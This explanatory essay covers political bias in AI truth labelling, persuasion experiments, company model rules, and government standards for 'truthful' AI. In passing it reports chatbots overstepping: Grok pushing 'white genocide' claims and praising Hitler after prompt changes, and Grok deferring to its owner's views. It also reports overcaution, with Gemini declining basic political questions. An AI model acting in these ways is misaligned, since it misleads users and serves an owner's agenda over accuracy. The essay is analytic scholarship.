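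The developer's choice of claims can also favour one side, even if every claim is labelled correctly. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, picked six economic beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists. Of the 2,414 Americans they first surveyed, 93% held at least one. The six include a belief in the benefits of rent control, which is more common on the American left, and the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, which is more common on the right. An AI persuader trained only on the tax claim would mostly correct Republicans, and one trained only on rent control would mostly correct Democrats.

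### Changing the judges

Researchers can test whether biased labellers explain an unequal result by replacing the labellers and checking whether the result persists. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a *Nature* study in which Mosleh and colleagues did this. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the American presidential election in October 2020, half with the hashtag #Trump2020 and half with #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

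The researchers then looked at which news sites these people had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites, and so did groups of lay people balanced between the parties. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* adds that there were 970 lay raters and that the Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings.

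This is good evidence that the difference in sharing was real, since Republican raters had no partisan reason to invent it. It is weaker evidence about why Twitter suspended anyone, because the researchers did not know the reason for each suspension. They say their results do not rule out bias at the company. They also rated whole sites, so an accurate article on a low-rated site counted against the person who shared it.

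The pattern may not be permanent either. Mosleh and colleagues found it in seven other datasets covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries, but they caution that people who share political news are unlike the general public and that other periods may differ. Reason suspects, without offering data, that Democrats shared more dubious claims than Republicans about why Hillary Clinton lost in 2016. Among American politicians, the gap widened quickly. According to *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, untrustworthy sites made up 5.9% of Republican politicians' links in 2016–2018 and 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1%. A developer therefore cannot measure the gap once and assume it will last.

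Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined individual posts instead of whole sites. They used Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections and X publishes those rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. The researchers inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed. From January 2023 to June 2024, users proposed 218,382 notes on posts in English by people whose party the researchers could infer, and 60% were on Republicans' posts. Of the 19,569 notes that raters found helpful, 70% were on Republicans' posts, or 2.3 times as many as on Democrats'. Two other ways of inferring party gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

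Requiring agreement across the political divide widened the gap, because raters found 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts helpful but only 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. If the gap had come only from Democrats writing unfair notes about Republicans, this requirement should have narrowed it. The gap was also not a result of Republicans posting more. Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 posts, even after Elon Musk bought the site in 2022.

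However, that sample counts posts, not readers. If Republicans' posts reached more people, they may have attracted more scrutiny, so part of the 2.3 figure may reflect attention rather than accuracy. Raters from both parties can also make the same mistake, as doctors of every political view did about airborne infection. But neither problem makes it likely that partisan labellers explain the whole gap.

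The gap also varied by subject. Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts about health but 64% of those about the economy. If the beliefs people bring to a chatbot follow the same pattern, an AI trained to persuade people of the truth will have a larger partisan effect when it discusses vaccines than when it discusses wages, even if its labels are equally accurate on both.

### Chatbots as campaigners

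An AI can also be less accurate when it argues for one side than for the other. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Chatbots talked with 2,306 Americans about Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, and with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' elections in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that promoted one of two leading candidates.

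The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts. The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

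An AI model did the fact-checking. Lin and colleagues had compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of lay people confirmed the difference between left and right, so a biased checker is unlikely to be the main cause. David Rand, a senior author of the study, offers another explanation in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Models learn from the internet, and if it contains more inaccurate claims from the right than from the left, they will pick up the same imbalance.

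Rand's explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The right-leaning candidates may have had fewer good arguments, or they may have had plenty and the models had learned the bad ones. Trump may also account for some of the result, since Rand told Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, that the pro-Trump chatbot in particular made far more inaccurate claims. Researchers could investigate by giving each chatbot a file of accurate evidence compiled by its candidate's own campaign. If the difference in accuracy disappeared, the models' knowledge would be the more likely cause.

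If a developer stopped both chatbots from making inaccurate claims, the one on the right would lose more of its material. Whether that would be fair depends on why it was less accurate. It would be fair if the lost claims had no accurate substitutes. But if better arguments existed and the model had never learned them, the rule would handicap one candidate because of a gap in the training data. It is unclear how much persuasive power either chatbot would lose. The pro-Harris chatbot was more accurate and more persuasive, but it was talking to different voters about a different candidate, so its accuracy may not be why it was more persuasive.

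### A political lean from non-political facts

The labels in these studies concerned political posts, news sites and candidates. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) asked whether labels on ordinary facts could also give a model a political lean. They trained reward models, which developers use to score text when training chatbots. The training data was true and false statements from four datasets: school science, facts about entities drawn from Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and obvious facts written by AI. Less than about 2% of any dataset was political, and the researchers removed the political content they found.

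They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of four datasets and three model sizes. The gap was usually wider in larger models.

The lean to the left varied by topic. It was strong on labour unions (−0.23), almost absent on the minimum wage (about −0.01), and reversed on taxes and on the death penalty (+0.15). Each figure is the sum of the paper's overall effect and its effect for that topic, and negative numbers favour the left.

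The researchers suspected that style might be responsible for the lean. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, for example, a model might confuse the two. They tested this with a simple model that could learn only from short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts but not on the other three datasets, so style does not explain most of the result. The researchers left the cause open but raised the possibility that the models had already learned from their original training texts which topics are political.

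These results are now mostly of historical interest. The largest model that Fulay and colleagues trained had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Another AI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the political statements and may have introduced its own biases. A reward model's score also doesn't measure persuasion. But the experiment shows a risk for anyone who hopes to avoid politics by labelling only uncontroversial facts. Training on school science can change how a model treats labour unions, even though no labeller has judged any claims about them. Inspecting the labels would not reveal such side effects, so a developer would have to test for them.

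### How far recent chatbots lean

Newer studies have tested finished chatbots, and their results depend heavily on the test. In mid-2026 the *Washington Post* asked six models roughly 30 disputed political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
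|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as a conservative chatbot, and Musk, who founded xAI, has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. Both chatbots still leaned left more often than right. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

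The newspaper limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a machine-written summary of the test. That leaves little room for a second argument, so some models might have been more balanced at their usual length. But Gemini gave both sides within the limit, so the limit cannot have forced the others to choose one.

A larger study found much less of a lean. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how researchers generated about 148,000 texts by giving six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues. They compared the positions in these texts with those of the parties in Sweden's 2026 election. The models favoured no single party and were mostly near the middle. GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, was the most neutral. Grok was the exception,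 with markedly different positions on migration, crime and gender.

GPT thus looked like the most one-sided model in the American test and the most neutral in the Swedish one. The two tests used different tasks and different political scales. A tax-funded public health system is a left-wing proposal in the United States and ordinary policy in Sweden, so a model that gave the same answer in both countries could count as left-wing only in the United States.

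Even within the United States, tests give conflicting results. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study that asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. In the *Post*'s test, Gemini had seemed almost perfectly balanced and Grok had leaned left. Chatbots evidently lean differently on news questions than on policy questions, so a single score for a chatbot's politics can mislead.

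### Do the facts lean, or do the models?

The simplest defence of a left-leaning model is that it reports the facts. The Decoder makes a version of this point against the *Post*'s scoring, noting that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights. A test may score a model as left-leaning for saying that human activity is warming the climate, but there is no accurate right-leaning answer. The studies with balanced raters partly support this defence. They found more falsehood on the American right, so an accurate model would contradict the right more often on the claims they covered.

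But this defence works only for factual questions. In the *Post*'s test, GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single public health insurer, and it argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. All three questions depend partly on values, so accuracy is not a good explanation for a model taking the same side on many such questions. The human rights part of The Decoder's objection has the same weakness, because people often disagree about what counts as a right.

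Training offers a better explanation for these cases. Fulay and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that models moved left after developers refined their behaviour. Fulay and colleagues also tested three reward models that developers had trained on people's preferences between answers, and all three scored left-leaning statements higher. This suggests that the people who rated answers, or the instructions they followed, contributed to the lean, though it does not show that anyone intended it.

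The original training texts probably matter too. Arya leaned left even though its maker wanted the opposite. The Decoder suggests that Grok leaned left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their answers. Owners can still shift a model's position on particular topics. In the *Post*'s test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Musk's public statements.

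Both accounts can therefore be right about the same model. A developer could separate them by sorting a test's questions into factual and value questions before scoring it. The developer would count errors on settled facts, regardless of which party they helped, and would treat a consistent lean in either direction on value questions as a product of training. The minimum wage raises both kinds of question, so it would need both treatments.

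### Can a model be politically neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no amount of sorting or retraining could make a model fully neutral, because nobody can entirely avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. In their view, the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and refusing to answer helps whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality also depends on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Neutrality is hard to verify, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be sure of a developer's intentions. AI models also learn from people who have political views, and a model that is balanced on average may still favour one side in a particular conversation.

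Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, sidestep the question, present every reasonable view, or take a side and label the answer's lean. Across all its answers, it can treat every user alike or mirror each user's politics, and the developer can publish the model's measured biases. Society can also have many models with different leanings.

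Each method has a drawback. A refusal leaves the user without help, and a model that refuses questions from only one side becomes biased overall. Presenting every view can create false balance. Mirroring may strengthen what the user already believes. An AI trained to persuade people of the truth has to take sides on facts, so few of these methods suit it, but it could still treat users alike and disclose its lean. Disclosure does not fully solve the problem, though, because Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people who knew about the bias.

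One reply is that the argument requires too many kinds of neutrality at once. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. Fisher and colleagues also accept that a model's principles could be neutral in their justification, at least for people who share values such as tolerance. A labeller who applies the same standard of evidence to every party, without regard to who benefits, is neutral in procedure and aim. The labels will still help one party more if the other is wrong more often. To equalise the effects, the labeller would have to excuse some of one party's falsehoods or reject some of the other's truths, so the impossibility of neutral effects does not justify a biased procedure.

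A sceptic can also ask how one model could be closer to neutral than another if there is no neutral point. For truth labels, comparing a labeller's error rates across parties gives a partial answer. If a labeller wrongly marks 2% of one party's true claims "false" and 8% of the other's, it is biased against the second party, whichever party it flags more often overall. A fair labeller should also catch the same share of each party's false claims. Someone must judge which claims were true to calculate these rates, and balanced panels can make that judgement harder to dismiss as partisan. The method does not extend to moral positions, such as those on the death penalty, because they have no error rate.

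Even an AI with equal error rates for both political sides may persuade people less if they think it favours the other side. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 2,144 Americans each discussed one of their economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. Some first read a warning that its training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without any warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more.

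The warning increased suspicion among supporters of both parties, but Republicans who saw no warning were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them. If a persuader's labels went mostly against one party, that party's politicians could issue such warnings and cite the labels as proof of bias, even if every label was correct. The party's supporters might then learn the least from the persuader despite having the most false beliefs to correct. The experiment did not test whether evidence of equal error rates would restore their trust.

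## How do AI companies draw the line, and have their owners moved it?

OpenAI, Google, Musk's xAI and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, have each published at least some of the instructions their models are meant to follow, so anyone who suspects that a chief executive decides what a chatbot presents as true can partly check. None of these texts describes an AI trained to persuade people of the truth. But all four companies have had to decide how a model should treat a claim that some of its users reject, and whoever makes that decision is doing a labeller's job.

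### OpenAI's change of rule

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which meant that the model should inform users without trying to influence them. If a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the model should give the scientific consensus and accept that the user could believe otherwise. OpenAI expected this rule to be the most contentious in the document, because people disagree about what is objectively true. It also described a rival approach, close to a truth-tracking persuader, in which the model treats truth as paramount and pushes users towards it while respecting their agency.

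In February 2025 OpenAI reorganised these rules under the title "Seek the truth together". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the model should default to objectivity, explore any topic from any perspective, and give users critical feedback when appropriate. This gave the model more room to disagree with people, but no permission to campaign. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. Steering includes selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics. The 2024 rule also survives in the ban on persuading users unasked. (The later updates mostly concern teenagers, apart from the August 2026 change on false premises.)

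*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists objectivity among the defaults that users can override, separately from a ban on helping with targeted political manipulation. Honesty is also a default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business wants to hide that its chatbot, Fred, is built on GPT-4. When a user asks about this, Fred pretends not to know, and OpenAI approves. OpenAI wants models to follow such instructions "without trying to police the truth", though a business that misleads people may be breaking its usage policies.

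OpenAI has made a firmer promise about its own products. It says it will never use system messages (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. Training can also change a model's answers, but OpenAI says only that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A company that sincerely believed its view of the minimum wage was correct could train a model to promote that view without breaking the promise about training, although it would break the rule against steering.

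Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Outsiders can send feedback. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative answers to sensitive prompts, and an AI model ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so the public's support was least clear where truth labels would matter most. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested and rejected others. It did not check with the participants that its proposals matched what they had meant.

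### Anthropic's reliance on the model's judgement

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) leaves more to the model's judgement. It says Claude's confidence in a claim should match the evidence, even if that conflicts with the position of official scientific or government bodies, and that Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Anthropic calls giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". In April 2020, a model that weighed the evidence well could have told users that the WHO had no good grounds for ruling out airborne spread. But a model with poor judgement could reject a sound consensus while trying to follow the same rule, much as Mbeki rejected the consensus on HIV.

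The constitution also forbids paltering, which is creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Claude may change people's beliefs by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. But Anthropic wants it to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that nudging them could have an outsized effect on society. Claude may still say that a claim is false.

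On politics, Claude should by default give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer its opinions. It should stay factually accurate on politically sensitive topics and try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". The consensus condition in effect separates settled claims from contested ones. Anthropic names no person or body to decide whether a consensus exists, so in practice Claude decides during the conversation, using judgement it acquired through Anthropic's training.

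Business customers can turn off Claude's balanced presentation of views, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice, but they can't have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. Outsiders have no procedure for challenging Claude's view of a disputed fact, and the constitution does not specify who must approve amendments, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

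### Google's consensus rule and xAI's distrust of the media

Google published its rules for Gemini in July 2024, according to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024). Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* states that the chatbot should convey no particular opinion unless the user tells it to, and should offer a range of views where there is no clear answer. If a user asks for arguments that the Moon landing was fake, Gemini should explain why the claim is not factual, but also give some of the popular arguments. If a user wants a letter on the benefits of lower taxes, Gemini should simply write it.

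Google has a stricter rule for medicine. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus and could cause serious harm. This works well for most quack cures. In the spring of 2020, though, someone at Google would have had to decide whether the WHO's statement counted as an established consensus when many scientists disagreed with it. Google doesn't say who makes such decisions. It uses a worldwide network of raters to train and test Gemini, talks to independent experts, and lets users rate or report an answer, but it doesn't promise those users a reasoned reply.

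xAI's published rules are mostly system prompts, which are short and easy to change. A copy of the prompt for its Grok 4 model, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025*, instructs the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media and from X users are biased. Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supports them well. When a user demands a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok may ignore the demand and look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". OpenAI and Google would generally have their models write what the user wanted.

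### Two claims under four sets of rules

The table compares the rules on a settled claim, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism, and a contested one, that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. It gives the answer each set of rules would probably produce if the model followed it.

| Company | Vaccine and autism | Minimum wage and jobs | Who decides what is settled | What an outsider can do |
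|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | States that the evidence shows no link, without pressing the user to agree | Describes the main views in proportion to their acceptance and support | The model, under rules that OpenAI staff approve | Send feedback on the rules |
| Anthropic | States that there is no link, even if an official body suggests otherwise | Sets out the competing findings and how uncertain they are | Claude, using judgement shaped by Anthropic | Send feedback |
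| Google | States that there is no link, and may mention why some people believe in one | Notes that people disagree and gives a range of sources | Google, with help from raters and experts | Rate or report an answer |
| xAI | Follows the studies and gives news coverage little weight | Makes its own assessment and may commit to a conclusion | Grok, under instructions that xAI can rewrite at any time | Read the published prompts and complain |

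All four should get the vaccine question right. But after the change to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's website, a model that relies on official sources needs guidance on whether to trust the agency, and only Anthropic's text directly addresses what to do when an official body departs from the evidence. On the minimum wage, three of the four would produce a roughly fair summary, and Grok might too.

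None of the four gives the vaccine sceptic or the restaurant owner a way to have a label overruled from outside the company.

### Grok and its owner

Grok provides the best-documented evidence on whether owners move the line. PolitiFact reports that in February 2025, X users found an instruction that kept the chatbot from naming Musk when they asked who spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He added that xAI left its prompts unprotected so users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

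On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Three months earlier, a South African court had dismissed the idea as imaginary, but Musk, who grew up in the country, had promoted similar claims. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI did not name the person but admitted the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised stricter review and began publishing its prompts on GitHub. The first ones described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

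If xAI's explanations are true, these two cases show that one employee could change what millions of people read. Neither case shows that Musk ordered anything. That summer, by contrast, Musk announced his aims in public.

In June a user asked Grok whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. It answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Musk called this objectively false, accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added the instructions about biased media and politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok imitate extremist posts on X. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users.

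xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the X bot's prompt that day. But the copy of Grok 4's prompt from 13 July still contains a version of it, with the requirement that the evidence be good. That requirement makes the instruction quite reasonable on paper. The trouble is that a model has to judge which claims meet it, and an instruction that singles out politically incorrect claims may tilt that judgement.

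A model can base its answers on its owner's opinions without anyone intending it to. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". Willison found no instruction to do this and guessed that Grok had reasoned from knowing who owned xAI. The company gave much the same explanation, saying the model had concluded that an AI has no opinions and so looked for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then instructed Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

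There is also direct evidence that Musk intended to change Grok's answers. When Grok told a user that July that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite concerns. A single change proves little, because chatbots often answer the same question differently. But *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that, by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while many answers on social issues had moved left. So Musk's company did move the line, though perhaps not as consistently as he wanted.

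### Rewriting the training data

On 21 June 2025 Musk wrote that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain the model on the result. He also invited X users to send in "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant things that were politically incorrect but true.

In effect, an AI would label each claim in the training data true or false, xAI would remove those labelled false, and the next model would learn from the rest. Filtering out bad data is common and often sensible, but the next model would have little way to detect a mistaken deletion. An AI that filtered a library of Jefferson biographies this way in 1990 might well have deleted Madison Hemings's memoir as an error. Musk did not explain how anyone could appeal against a deletion, and followers who volunteer divisive facts are not a representative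 panel.

In October 2025 xAI launched a smaller version of the idea, Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok as a rival to Wikipedia. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them. In January 2026 *The Guardian* found that ChatGPT was citing Grokipedia in answers on some obscure subjects, including Iranian institutions. This meant that xAI's judgments about what is true were reaching ChatGPT users, who might have come for a second opinion.

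SpaceX, which Musk also runs, acquired xAI in February 2026, so control of xAI has not become more dispersed. But Grok still leaned left in the *Washington Post*'s test a few months later.

### Complaints about the other companies

Conservatives have made the opposite complaint about Grok's rivals. In February 2024 Gemini generated pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and of America's founders that included people of historically implausible races. Google stopped it from generating images of people. The company explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to exclude cases where a range was plainly wrong. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called some of Gemini's responses biased and "completely unacceptable". The error could happen without anyone at Google believing the pictures were accurate, because the company had applied a general preference without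 checking whether it contradicted settled facts.

Google later became more cautious, and Android Authority objected that Gemini was declining basic political questions. Best of AI, a news-summary site, reports that when Gemini did answer, it struggled to identify the sitting American president and vice president, which Google attributed to confusion over a president's nonconsecutive terms. By OpenAI's standards, refusing to answer such questions is itself a kind of agenda. Google seems to have changed course since then, given that Gemini consistently presented both sides in the *Post*'s test.

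The same site says that Silicon Valley figures accused AI companies of censorship, and that OpenAI and Anthropic adjusted their models to handle sensitive topics better. OpenAI published its February 2025 rules three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and some observers suspected the company of trying to please him. OpenAI denied this and said the change reflected its long-held belief in giving users more control. Both explanations could be true, and the motive can't be determined from the text of the rules. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to claims that the company's models were uniquely biased. He cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less biased than most competitors.

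### How companies measure their own bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their own tests. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with slants from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI model graded the tested models' answers for five faults: presenting political opinions as their own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity the most.

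OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed any sign of political bias. The percentage would be higher among political responses alone, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. ChatGPT was reported to receive roughly 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so OpenAI's estimate would allow for up to 250,000 biased responses daily.

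Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair set the same task from opposite political sides, such as an essay arguing for the Democrats' health policy and one arguing for the Republicans'. An AI grader judged whether the model had helped both sides equally well.

| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
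| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic published its questions and grading method and ranked two competitors above its own models, which makes the result more credible. But the models it tested are now old, the test covered only American politics, and Claude did the main grading.

A more basic criticism is that such tests measure tone and balance more than truth. The technology site Ars Technica observed that none of OpenAI's five criteria measures accuracy. Paired requests don't measure it either, so a model that invented equally good statistics for both parties could score 100%.

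The problem is worse for a truth-tracking persuader, because the test would penalise it for arguing better for the true side, as it is meant to. Suppose 20% of the pairs concern factual claims where one side is wrong, and the persuader argues much better for the right side. Even if it treated both sides identically on everything else, it could score no more than 80%, well below GPT-5. The developer could not tell it from a partisan model by the score alone. The developer would have to score the factual questions separately for accuracy, and someone would have to label which side of each is right.

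### What a published rule guarantees

Anthropic says it publishes its constitution so that people can tell intended behaviour from unintended, which is a good reason. When Grok brought up white genocide in a thread about baseball, nobody outside xAI could look up whether the company had intended this. Published rules also let people accuse a company of breaking its word. Anyone can compare versions of OpenAI's Model Spec to see what the company changed.

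OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, partly because it writes rules up to three months ahead of what the models can do and partly because training has unintended effects. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring the gap, though OpenAI is testing its own compliance.

Publication also doesn't guarantee that the rules are complete. OpenAI says that the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. xAI's case is more troubling. Its apology for the July posts quoted a line telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison searched the history of prompts xAI had published since May, and the line was not there. There may be an innocent explanation, such as separate software that added the line. Even so, people who relied on the published prompts to monitor Grok had been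 reading an incomplete set.

Users caught the February instruction about Musk because Grok would reveal its prompt to anyone who asked. That check is weaker at OpenAI, which tells its models to keep the wording of their hidden instructions private by default. A change made through training is even harder to catch, since there may be no instruction to leak. Outsiders can show that a model's answers have changed by asking it the same questions before and after an update, as *The New York Times* did with Grok. They would need access to the company's records to find out who changed the answers and on what evidence.

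## What happens when governments define truthful AI?

A government could order an AI company to open its records. It could also decide for itself which answers count as truthful, by law, as China did in 2023, or by refusing to buy models that answer differently, as the United States did in 2025.

### How capture would work

Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that political interests could capture a body that judges whether AI is truthful. In their account, this can happen without a conspiracy. On a politicised subject, whoever appoints the judges, human or AI, picks ones who share their politics, and the first rulings favour that side. Later judges treat those rulings as precedent, or rely on AI systems that the same body once judged truthful, so the bias can last long after the original judges have gone.

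A captured body's power depends on when it acts. An adjudicator rules on statements a model has already made, so it can censor individual claims. A certifier inspects models before release, so it could insist on what Evans and colleagues call "brainwashed" systems. Suppose a certifier's test contains 1,000 claims, and political appointees have mislabelled 100 of them. A perfectly accurate model would score 90%. If the pass mark is 95%, that model fails, and any model that passes must repeat at least 50 of the errors.

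Plenty of people would have a motive to skew a standard for truthful AI. Evans and colleagues mention a ruling party that wants to keep a scandal quiet and a corporation with a poor environmental record. They add that some powerful people might accept limits on their own AI to have their opponents' AI limited too, which gives rivals a reason to support a standard that is fair to both.

A commenter in an online discussion of Evans and colleagues' paper argues that capture is a matter of degree, measured by the percentage of a body's verdicts that are wrong because of bias, and that many of the questions people ask an AI have little to do with politics. A reader on another forum discussing the paper expected "Ministries of Truth" to train AI to follow a party line, and people to trust the AI more because an official body had certified it. Both could be right, because a body that judged engineering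 and chemistry well would earn a reputation for accuracy, and the public would probably extend that trust to its few political verdicts.

In a Forethought essay, Finnveden argues that the value of a ban on blatant AI falsehoods depends on who judges the claims and how blatant a falsehood must be to be banned. The judge also decides which claims meet that standard, so a high standard protects dissent only if the judge is honest and careful about uncertainty. If the WHO had judged claims about airborne COVID-19 in March 2020, a ban limited to blatant falsehoods could still have silenced an AI that correctly said the virus was airborne.

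### The American order and memo

The American policy began on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order instructs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That exception is sensible because it lets developers give a model a slant if they disclose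 it.

The two principles can conflict, because the order's account of DEI includes ideas that are partly factual, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. For example, researchers have sent American employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and have usually found that names common among Black Americans get fewer replies. A model that reports this result follows the first principle, but an official who regards systemic racism as a dogma might think it breaks the second, and the order has no rule for which principle prevails. The order casts suspicion on some contested claims before anyone has looked at the evidence for them, although it lists no forbidden answers and appoints no judges.

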